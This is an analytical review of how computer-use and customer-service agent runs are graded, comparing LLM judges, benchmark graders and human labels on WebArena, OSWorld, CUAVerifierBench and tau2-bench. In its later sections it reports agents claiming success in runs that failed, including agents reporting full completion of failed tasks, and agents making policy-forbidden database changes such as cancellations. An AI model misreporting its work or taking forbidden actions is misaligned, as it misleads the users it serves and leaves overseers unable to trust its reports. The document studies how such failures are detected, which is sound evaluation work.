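The process and outcome verdicts differ when something outside the agent's control stops it. Suppose an agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login to add it to the cart, and the user hasn't supplied one. If the agent reports this clearly, it gets full process credit. The outcome is still a failure because the product isn't in the user's cart. With only one verdict, a judge would have to either penalize the agent for the login requirement or report to the user that the task was done.

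When computing success rates, Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 0.8 as a success. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of runs when judged by process and 39.9% when judged by outcome. Blocked runs may not explain the whole gap, because an agent can earn 80% of the process points and still make a mistake that ruins the result.

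### What 85% agreement can hide

He and colleagues reported 85.3% agreement between their judge and people, and Xue and colleagues reported 85.7% for WebJudge with o4-mini, averaged over six agents. Neither figure says how often the judge passes a failed run. If *π* is the share of runs that succeeded, then

agreement = *π* · (1 − FNR) + (1 − *π*) · (1 − FPR),

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed. A judge that passes 57 of them, and also passes 12 of the 40 failures, agrees with people on 57 + 28 = 85 runs. Its false-positive rate is 30%. If the same judge graded a weaker agent that succeeded in 20 of 100 runs, agreement would fall to 75% without any change in either error rate.

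The published figures for WebVoyager imply that its judge passed roughly 15% to 22% of the runs that people marked as failed. The judge passed 58.3% of the 300 runs, agreed with people on 85.3%, and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people had each passed as many runs as they did, but chosen them at random.

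By the same arithmetic, WebJudge had a false-positive rate of about 9% and a false-negative rate of about 23% in its developers' test. With o4-mini, it was somewhat strict. With GPT-4o, it overstated every agent's success rate, in one case giving 40.1% when human evaluation gave 30.0%.

Kappa is useful when nearly all runs have the same label. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, one judge assessed the simulated user's side of the conversation. It agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs, but its kappa was 0.142. The annotator had passed 90 of the runs, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90.

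People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 phone-agent runs, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the success labels before discussing their differences. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time is not far below that. But careful people probably disagree mostly about ambiguous runs, whereas a judge can pass a run that plainly failed.

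Agreement rates also depend on which runs are judged. Xue and colleagues tested WebVoyager's judge on Online-Mind2Web and found that it agreed with people 73.9% of the time when using GPT-4o and 78.7% when using o4-mini. Agreement fell sharply as runs grew longer. OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots per run, while He and colleagues had tested the judge on 15-step runs.

### The test on CUAVerifierBench

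Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to measure the two kinds of error separately. In-house experts labelled its 140 runs on WebTailBench, and outside annotators labelled its 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. All 246 runs come from one agent, Microsoft's Fara-7B. The table gives each judge's errors on the outcome.

| Judge and model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
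|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier passed far fewer failed runs than the older judges did in their standard versions, but it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Even passing 8% of failed runs matters when an agent rarely succeeds. Based on the accuracy figures, only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded. The verifier passed about 12 of these and about 7 failed runs, so more than a third of its passes were wrong. For WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, about three quarters of passes were wrong.

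The same team built the verifier and the benchmark, which affects the two sets differently. The team used the 140 runs to measure its progress while developing the verifier, over 32 experiments in three weeks, so the 1% comes from runs that the verifier had been tuned for. The in-house experts also followed the team's guidelines on what counts as success, so a judge with a different but defensible standard would score lower.

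Two annotators first judged each of the 106 runs on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. The table uses the later labels, which the verifier could have influenced. Measured against the first labels, the verifier's false-positive rate is 5%, but its false-negative rate is 62%, meaning it failed most of the runs that people had passed without its help.

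After seeing the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 outcome labels (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had passed an agent searching for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, because the search filters were right, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the results. A detailed explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong or trivial, and the study design doesn't separate such cases from real corrections. Annotators didn't see the older judges' reasons, so using the later labels to compare the judges favours the Universal Verifier.

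This weakens the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The verifier's kappa is 0.58 with the later labels, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators, but only 0.39 with the independent labels, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

WebJudge's measured error rate depends partly on the labels it is compared with. It passed about 9% of failed runs in Xue and colleagues' test, but 40% of the failed runs among the 106 in Microsoft's CUAVerifierBench. Both tests used the same model and tasks from the same benchmark, but they differed in the agents and in the evidence behind the labels. Xue and colleagues' annotators worked from the task, actions and screenshots, as WebJudge does. In the Microsoft study, a run could also fail because of what the agent told the user. One agent found the right page of New York transit maps and extracted the names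 of the Brooklyn ones, but never gave the user the list, which a judge can't detect without reading the final answer.

### Better models or better design

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 made them stricter. On the 140 runs, WebVoyager's judge passed 10% of the failed runs, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of the successful ones, up from 24%. WebJudge with GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the successful runs. On the 106 runs, the trade-off was better, especially for WebVoyager's judge, whose false positive rate fell by 32 points while its false negative rate rose by 6. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

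Their other experiments suggest a more mixed explanation, in which most of the fall in false positives comes from the newer model, while the design keeps that model from rejecting so many good runs. When they ran the whole Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, it passed 36% of the failures among the 140 runs and rejected 12% of the successes. WebVoyager's judge, using the same model, passed 45% of the failures and rejected 24% of the successes. The design therefore reduces both kinds of error, but with GPT-4o the false-positive rate is still far from zero.

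Other judges have done much better in their builders' tests. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports on a judge that scores agents in 16 applications and selects runs for training. Three annotators who did not know the judge's scores checked 480 runs it had accepted and 480 it had rejected. Of the accepted runs, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were full successes. The paper calls this a false-negative rate, but it is a share of the rejected runs, so it isn't comparable with the 31% and 32% above. Adjusted for how often the judge accepts runs, its agreement with the annotators was 97.0%. This is good evidence that a judge can be reliable in a particular setting, but not much evidence about live websites.

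### Judging long runs

*WebVoyager*'s test runs had at most 15 steps. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test judges on much longer work, and they give rather different impressions.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people rather than agents. Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other one. In one failure, the instruction specifies a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports it correctly. After review, the benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps.

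Because of the swap, a judge can't tell whether a run succeeded by how competent it looks. When the researchers hid the instruction from Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, it called almost every run a success. When it saw the instruction but only the last screenshot, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 49.1%, no better than guessing. When it saw the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, its balanced accuracy was 57.7%.

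The researchers selected 528 of the items as a hard set because three other models often misjudged them. Some judges received the whole run at once. Others used tools to search the recorded actions and open screenshots, but they could not open the applications.

| Judge | How it read the run | Successes it passed | Failures it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% |
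| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.5 with tools had the best balanced accuracy, 80.9%, and looked at an average of about 12 screenshots per run. Qwen's balanced accuracy was higher without tools (77.6% against 70.4%), mainly because it rejected fewer good runs. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges without tools, which read everything at once, received shrunken screenshots, and the software around the model also changed. On the easier 683 items, most of the judges scored between 84% and 96%. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

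Side effects were the hardest failures to identify. Across all the items, GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and named the side effect in 24.1% of the cases that had one, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.1%, and the other judges in less than 10%. The judges didn't necessarily pass the rest, since they could reject a run for another reason. But Claude Opus 4.7, for example, passed a run in which the person completed a project update and also posted to a company-wide Slack channel, which nobody had asked for.

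These error rates may not carry over to the work of real agents. The failures show the wrong task done competently. They lack the loops, crashes and abandoned attempts that agents produce, which are probably easier to spot. The hard set was also designed to be hard. The reviewers dropped 327 candidate successes because of unresolved doubts, so the remaining successes may be clearer than usual.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got better results in *OSWorld-Pro* by asking the judge smaller questions. Their 305 desktop tasks have 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. For every step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels. The researchers then gave a model the whole run and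 asked it the same questions.

The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second human. It did much worse on feasibility and progress, with macro-F1 scores of 61.9 and 74.7 out of 100, while people scored 91.6 and 94.1. (Macro-F1 gives the yes and no answers equal weight.) The judge called too few cases infeasible, 5.1% compared with 15.3% for people, and more reasoning made this worse.

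Both weak spots concern the process rather than the outcome. When annotators in the Microsoft study judged independently, they also agreed less about process (a kappa of 0.45) than about outcome (0.57). For example, a step that adds a feature but introduces a bug could count as progress or not. When scoring agents, Wang and colleagues avoid the judge's main weakness by using human decisions about which subgoals are feasible.

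The 94.1% figure is for single subgoals, but the benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. If errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in only about 58% of nine-subgoal tasks, and a second human in about 67%. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, so the true figures should be higher. Still, near-human accuracy on subgoals doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict on the whole task.

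## Web and desktop runs relabelled by people

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests whether transcript judges or the benchmarks' own graders make more mistakes. It compares both sets of verdicts on the same web-agent runs with judgments made by people. The 1,302 runs come from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks come from WebArena, VisualWebArena (a variant whose tasks depend on images), AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++, which combines WorkArena's office tasks into longer workflows.

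For each run, an expert recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. The benchmark's official grader and 12 transcript judges also gave verdicts on each run. Lù and colleagues' own judge design answers the expert's three questions in a single model call. The 89.3% agreement between experts mentioned earlier covers only the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, so we don't know how consistent the labels are on the other four benchmarks.

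These agents and judges date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Most faults in the official graders, however, remain until someone repairs the benchmark.

### What each grader would report

| Grader | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official graders | 83.8% | 55.9% | about 4% |
| Most precise judge, using GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | about 14% |

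The last column uses the conversion from the first section and the overall success rate from the experts' labels, 27.3% (356 of 1,302 runs). The official graders seldom passed a failed run but missed almost half of the successful ones. The judge missed far fewer successes but passed about three times as many failures.

The collection holds about 266 failures for every 100 successes. The official graders would pass about 67 of those 366 runs, and the judge about 119. Both totals would be lower in a set of 100 successes and 100 failures, because there would be fewer failures to pass by mistake.

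| Set of runs | True successes | Official graders pass | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 runs, the study's own mix | 100 | 67 (11 wrongly) | 119 (36 wrongly) |
| 200 runs, half successful | 100 | 60 (4 wrongly) | 97 (14 wrongly) |

In the second row, the judge's total is almost exactly right only because it rejects 17 good runs and passes 14 bad ones, so its errors nearly cancel. This would be a problem for someone who wants to know which runs succeeded, though not for someone who wants only the agent's success rate.

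The second row is also calculated with the judge's error rates unchanged, which may be optimistic. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 runs in the collection in which the agent ran out of steps, and the experts had passed only 44. A judge can probably reject most runs that break off in the middle. In the other 595 runs the agent stopped by itself, and 312 of these succeeded, which is close to the half-and-half mix. The 283 failures among them are likely to look more finished. If all of the judge's false positives were among these 283, its false-positive rate on them would be about 45%.

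### Three agents on WebArena

The table shows the success rates of three of the agents on WebArena according to each method.

| Agent's model | Experts | Judge | WebArena's grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first in every column, but the other two models change order. The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, while the judge and WebArena's grader both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. All nine percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 78, so GPT-4o leads by seven runs according to the experts, while Qwen2.5-VL leads by two according to the judge and three according to the grader. Seventy-eight runs are too few to establish which model makes the better agent, but every method graded the same runs, so the reversal comes from the grading and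 not from chance differences between the runs.

The judge and WebArena's grader ranked the agents in the same wrong order for different reasons, so agreement between two automatic graders is weak evidence that either is right. The judge overstated every agent's success rate, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-VL but only 8 for GPT-4o. The grader understated every agent's success rate, by 24 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent, but only 4 for Qwen2.5-VL. This reduced the gap between those two agents from 22 points to a single run.

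The correct answer to one WebArena question was Acadia National Park. The agent named the right park, but the program rejected the reply because its wording differed from the stored text. A judge could easily have recognised the answer as correct. In another task, the user wanted to buy a cereal. The agent put it in the cart but never placed the order, and the judge passed the run. A program that looked for an order in the shop's records would have caught this.

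### An audit of recorded failures

The official graders' recall was 91.9% on WorkArena, 53.8% on WebArena and 38.5% on WorkArena++. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined missed successes using 150 runs that official graders had scored as failures. Of these, 93 came from *AgentRewardBench* and 57 from released runs on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, read every run with its screenshots and decided whether the agent had really failed. If it had not, they recorded whether the grader had rejected good work or the task was broken. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These included all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. If the two groups agreed on a run, their label was used; otherwise,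 a majority vote decided it. The remaining 46 runs kept the label both models had given them.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Good work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The rejected work and the broken tasks together make up the 15.3% of wrong verdicts. All five WebArena errors came from answer matching. One task asked about the top ten posts in a forum on books, and the agent was marked wrong even though it correctly listed the five that recommended a single book. WorkArena's program checks records and fields instead of the agent's words, and the audit found no wrong verdicts on that benchmark. If the two benchmarks had the same error rate, all five errors would be in WebArena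 only about 2% of the time.

Checks on records aren't always more reliable than answer matching. OSWorld's grader also inspects the final state, and it rejected eight correct solutions because the check didn't cover the valid method the agent had used. AssistantBench relies entirely on answer matching, and none of its five wrong verdicts in this sample came from rejecting a good answer. They came from dead search engines and CAPTCHAs that stopped the agent from working at all.

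The number of correct outcomes a task allows is probably a better explanation. An order in WorkArena has a fixed set of fields with one right value each, so a program can compare them safely. A reply in English, an edited document or a desktop setting can be correct in many forms. A check that stores only one of those forms will mark some correct work as failed, whether it reads text or files.

WorkArena++ doesn't fit this explanation well. Its tasks run on the same business software, yet its official grader passed only 38.5% of the runs that experts called successful. The percentages for this benchmark could come from as few as 13 successful runs, so the figure may be mostly noise. Longer workflows also give the grading program more conditions that can fail a run, and an expert reading the run might have missed a wrong field that the program detected.

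### How far to trust the audit

The rate for each benchmark is rough because it is based on 23 to 57 runs. A 95% interval for the share of good work among recorded failures runs from about 10% to 42% for WebArena, from 7% to 25% for OSWorld and from 0% to 14% for WorkArena. The overall rate of 15.3% has an interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Because the audit covered only recorded failures, a benchmark with very lenient checks could look perfect.

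The labellers disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that all of them labelled, the share of wrong verdicts was 7.7% according to Claude Sonnet, 13.5% according to both GPT-5.5 and one human group, and 20.2% according to the other human group. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of these runs, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement should be higher on ordinary runs, since this set includes every run on which the models disagreed.

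When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. Someone checking a benchmark's failures from text logs alone would therefore miss many of the grader's mistakes.

For WebArena, the experts' labels in *AgentRewardBench* offer a rough comparison. WebArena's grader recorded 167 failures for the three agents in the table above. If the grader's precision for these agents was 79.0%, as it was for the benchmark as a whole, about 49 of those failures (29%) were actually successes. That is compatible with the audit's 5 in 23. But the two estimates aren't independent, because Dong and colleagues took their WebArena runs from the same collection and relabelled them.

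### A newer agent

In October 2026, Gan, He and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, using GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena. They ran the agent with limits of 15 and 25 steps, each with and without written guidance on navigating the sites. WebArena's original grader scored the runs, and people reviewed the failures.

| Setting | Successes recorded by the grader | Successes after review |
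|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers turned 47 of 468 recorded failures (10%) into successes. That is well below the shares in the older studies, though the reviewers' rules may explain part of the difference. They changed a verdict only if the environment or the final answer demonstrably met the request. The agent's own progress notes could support a correction but were never enough on their own. This caution was justified, since the agent reported 100% completion in seven failed runs in the best setting.

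Even so, across the four settings the grader missed about 20% of the successes counted after review. Its errors also distorted the measured effect of the step limit. In the runs without guidance, the grader counted six fewer successes with a limit of 25 steps than with a limit of 15, which would suggest that the agent went off course after finishing the task. After review, the difference was one task.

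Some of these corrections are debatable. In one run, the agent worked out that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, then produced final actions in an invalid format. Gan and colleagues describe the browsing as successful. A user who never received a usable reply might disagree, and a developer would want to know about the formatting fault either way. As in the July audit, nobody reviewed the runs that the grader had passed, so any wrongly passed runs would have gone unnoticed.

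### A dispute over what counts as success

All these error rates depend on who labelled the runs. Rosset and colleagues, who built Microsoft's Universal Verifier, think the *AgentRewardBench* experts were too lenient. One of their own experts reviewed 30 randomly chosen runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had passed and in which the agent had stopped by itself, and rejected 8.

In the case described, the user asked the agent to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a listing with a phone screenshot. A busy annotator could easily pass this, but the rejection seems right.

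Rosset and colleagues call 0.27 (8 in 30) a false-positive rate, but it is the share of passes that were wrong. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 44%, and it comes from one reviewer applying Microsoft's own guidelines.

Some of this disagreement is normal between any two experts. The two *AgentRewardBench* experts disagreed on about 10.7% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the agent's success rate was 42.3%. If each expert was the one who rejected the run in half of those disagreements, each would have rejected about 13% of the runs the other passed, or roughly 4 in 30. Microsoft's reviewer rejected twice as many, which suggests a stricter standard as well as ordinary disagreement.

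If Microsoft's reviewer was right and the same share held for all the labelled successes, about 27 of every 100 were really failures. The judge rejected only 17 of every 100 labelled successes, so it would have passed at least 10 of those 27 failures. Its precision would fall from 69.8% to between 47% and 61%, depending on how many of the 27 it passed.

Correcting the labels could raise or lower the official graders' scores. The graders had rejected 44 of the 100 labelled successes. If all 27 disputed runs were among those, the graders were right to reject them, and their recall would rise from 56% to 77%. If the disputed runs were spread evenly, recall would stay at 56% and precision would fall from 84% to about 61%. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing how the official graders scored the eight rejected runs. Microsoft's reviewer also didn't check any runs that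 the experts had failed, so any successes the experts wrongly failed remain uncounted.

### Repairs to WebArena

The two published repairs of WebArena take nearly opposite approaches to answer matching. *WebArena Verified* still uses a program to compare answers, but makes the answers easier to compare. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent asked for monthly order counts writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the program converts these to full month names before comparing them with the stored answer. It also converts dates, currencies and coordinates to a standard format.

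This works only if the agent returns its answer in a predictable structure. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, tasks now describe the expected format and ask for things that a program can verify. The benchmark therefore no longer needs a model to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing. The grader returns the same result every time, and anyone can rerun it on old logs. However, the agent has to follow a format that a human customer would never mention, so a run can still fail because its answer is formatted wrongly.

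The repaired checks also prevent some undeserved passes. When a task asked for information, the original grader could pass an agent that only opened the page containing it. The repaired grader also compares the kind of operation the agent reports with the kind the task required, so it fails an agent that reports only navigating.

*WebArena Verified* reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent it evaluated. If the old grader missed 46% of successes, as it did in *AgentRewardBench*, a relative reduction of 11% would leave it missing about 41%, and a reduction of 11 percentage points would leave 35%. Neither would bring WebArena close to WorkArena's 8%, though a different agent could have started from a much lower rate. Scores may not rise after the repair, because the stricter checks remove some passes while the more flexible comparisons add others.

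*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, corrects 71 tasks with wrong labels and replaces string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. It counts 176 tasks in the original benchmark that only require the answer to include certain words and 45 that require an exact match. A reply that lists the right name among several wrong ones can pass the first kind of test, and a correct reply with an extra word can fail the second. A model judge can handle both cases. Voting reduces random errors. If each judge independently erred 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong in less than 1% of cases. Voting does not correct a misunderstanding that all five judges share, which is likely when they are all the same model.

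As a result, "success on WebArena" now refers to several different measurements. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* adds another by combining the revised tasks with the older checks and leaving out all 31 tasks that span more than one site. The hard subset of *WebArena Verified* has also changed, from 137 tasks when it was introduced to 258 in the current release. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same versions of the tasks and the grader.

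## Customer-service episodes scored by database and by judge

Unlike the web tasks in the previous section, the tasks in τ²-bench come with a written policy, and the agent must refuse some requests. Im scored 2,160 customer-service runs from this benchmark both by database and by judge. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks 12 times, with various safeguards switched on or off. The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice, including the tool calls, and a split decision counted as a pass.

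Im's counts give this table:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database score passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Database score failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The database score and the judge agreed on 56.2% of the runs. A judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed on 53.4%, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.07. The judge passed 92.3% of the runs that the database score failed, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

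Two readings of the same run agreed 98.2% of the time, mainly because the judge passed almost every run. It passed about 95% of the runs on each reading, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would agree about 90% of the time.

### What people concluded about 120 runs

The database score can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague at the same company labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the reference states or any grader's verdict. For each run, they recorded whether the agent had handled the request correctly (which could mean refusing it), whether the final state complied with the policy, and whether the agent had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed on 84.2% of the runs about the request, 75.0% about the change, and only 65.0% about the policy. Agreement on the policy rose to 74.2% (a kappa of 0.31) after they met to settle the criterion. They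 resolved the remaining disagreements in a final meeting.

The table covers whether the agent handled the request correctly. The sample over-represents some kinds of run, so the percentages are weighted to estimate the result for all 2,160 runs.

| Grader | Wrongly passed, share of all runs | Wrongly failed, share of all runs | False-positive rate (derived) | False-negative rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
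| Database score | 7.0% | 11.2% | 16% | 20% |
| Judge | 39.9% | 1.8% | 92% | 3% |
| Judge with the policy | 37.8% | 0.0% | 88% | 0% |
| Two-fact check (explained below) | 21.6% | 1.9% | 50% | 3% |

The 39.9% that Im calls a false-pass rate must be a share of all runs, not just failed ones, because 39.9% and 1.8% together account for all of the judge's disagreement with people, apart from rounding (it agreed with them on 58.4% of runs). A grader that passed everything would have agreed with people 56.8% of the time, so 56.8% of the runs succeeded and 43.2% failed. Dividing 39.9 by 43.2 gives a false-positive rate of 92%, which means the judge hardly distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

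The database score wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs at similar rates, so the errors nearly cancel in the total. Its overall success rate would be 52.6%, close to the true rate of 56.8%, while the judge's would be about 95%. Anyone using the database score to select individual successful runs would still miss a fifth of them.

### Forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, as in the forbidden cancellation. The judge passed all 11, but it had read shortened transcripts with long tool results cut off, and 57 of the 120 transcripts exceeded the limit on total length. Im therefore repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger judges. The last column covers the 55 runs that people had approved on all three questions.

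| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Database score | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly a better judge than the older models. Without the policy, its false-positive rate over all the labelled runs was about 30% and its false-negative rate about 23%, by the same conversion as above. With only 11 forbidden changes, the estimate is imprecise, and 6 passes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 23% to 83%.

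With the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the good work. Im concludes that the document made the judge stricter without making it more discerning. However, the annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state, so they could approve a run in which the agent skipped a required confirmation but ended with a permitted change. A judge with the policy could fail the same run for the skipped step. Some of the 40 rejections may therefore reflect a definition of success that differs from the annotators'.

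With all safeguards off, Im's agents made forbidden changes in 58 of 300 airline runs but only 2 of 240 retail runs. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent must prevent a forbidden change. If all 58 runs were on those tasks, Im's agents made a forbidden change in about 40% of their attempts at them. The newer GPT-5.4 agent tested in *PolicyGuide* failed 13.5% of its attempts at such tasks, counting failures of any kind, so forbidden changes have become less common but still occur.

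One of Im's safeguards had GPT-4.1 mini check the evidence before each change to the database. Neither this check nor the additional safeguards significantly reduced forbidden changes. In one retail run, the checker rejected a valid order change five times because it could not confirm that the order was pending. The status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, but the software preparing the checker's input kept only the first 800 characters. More than half of the retail tool results were longer than that.

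### A check that compares two facts

The two-fact check needs no language model. It passes a run if the task called for a change to the database and one occurred, or if the task called for no change and none occurred.

| | A change occurred | No change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The task called for a change | Pass | Fail: missed action |
| The task called for no change | Fail: forbidden change | Pass: correct refusal |

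The first fact comes from the benchmark's answer key, where a task calls for a change if its reference actions include any call that modifies data. The second comes from the tool log. The check therefore uses one yes-or-no item from the answer key instead of the full final state.

The check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but that follows from how Im defined them. A run counted as a forbidden change if people judged the decision wrong and a change had occurred in a task that called for none, and the check tests for the second condition. Its results on other errors are more informative. People judged the decision about changing the database wrong in 53 runs, and the check caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden changes and 13 runs where a required change was missing. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the check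 would pass a run in which the agent moved a passenger to the wrong flight.

The check agreed with people 76.6% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy agreed with them 73.7% of the time, a difference well within the sampling error. The check, a free program, did about as well as the best judge, but only because it had been given part of the answer.

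Im suggests that a company could supply this information by writing down, for each type of request, whether it should lead to a change. That would work for a request such as "What is my baggage allowance?", which should never change anything, but not for cancellations, because the correct response depends on the fare, the insurance and when the customer booked. For those, the company would have to turn its rules into code and run that code on the customer's booking.

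### Agents that claim success in failed runs

In a false success, unlike a forbidden cancellation, the agent hasn't done what it says it did. The customer leaves believing the change was made, and nobody has a reason to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench runs from the public leaderboard. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

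The benchmark had marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. A program searched the last message of each for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. It labelled 616 runs as false successes (36% of failures, or 6% of all runs) and 753 as honest failures. The other 361 matched both patterns or neither. Human labels matched the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs, which excluded these unclear cases.

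The program didn't check the database for the specific change the agent claimed. The 616 could therefore include runs in which the agent made a forbidden cancellation and truthfully reported it, since the benchmark failed the run and the agent's message included "successfully cancelled". They could also include runs in which the agent changed the right booking in the wrong way. The 616 are failed runs with a confident ending, and the number of false successes in the strict sense is probably smaller.

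These confident endings made up 45% of failures in the airline domain, 47% in retail and only 3% in telecom. Advani suggests that telecom differs because the simulated customer operates the phone and can see whether it works, which makes it hard for the agent to claim a fix that didn't happen. The search patterns may also explain part of the gap, since they fit bookings and refunds better than phones. For example, none of them match "Your mobile data is working again". But even if every unclear telecom run were a false success, telecom's share would rise only to 21%. With only one such domain and 15 cases, Advani's explanation is plausible but not established.

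The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, but in its false successes it tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

### Judges compared with word counts

Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from real ones. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, which gives every run a failure score *s*. The accuracy measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half:

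AUROC = *P*(*s*_false > *s*_real) + ½ · *P*(*s*_false = *s*_real).

A perfect grader scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Unlike precision, the measure doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

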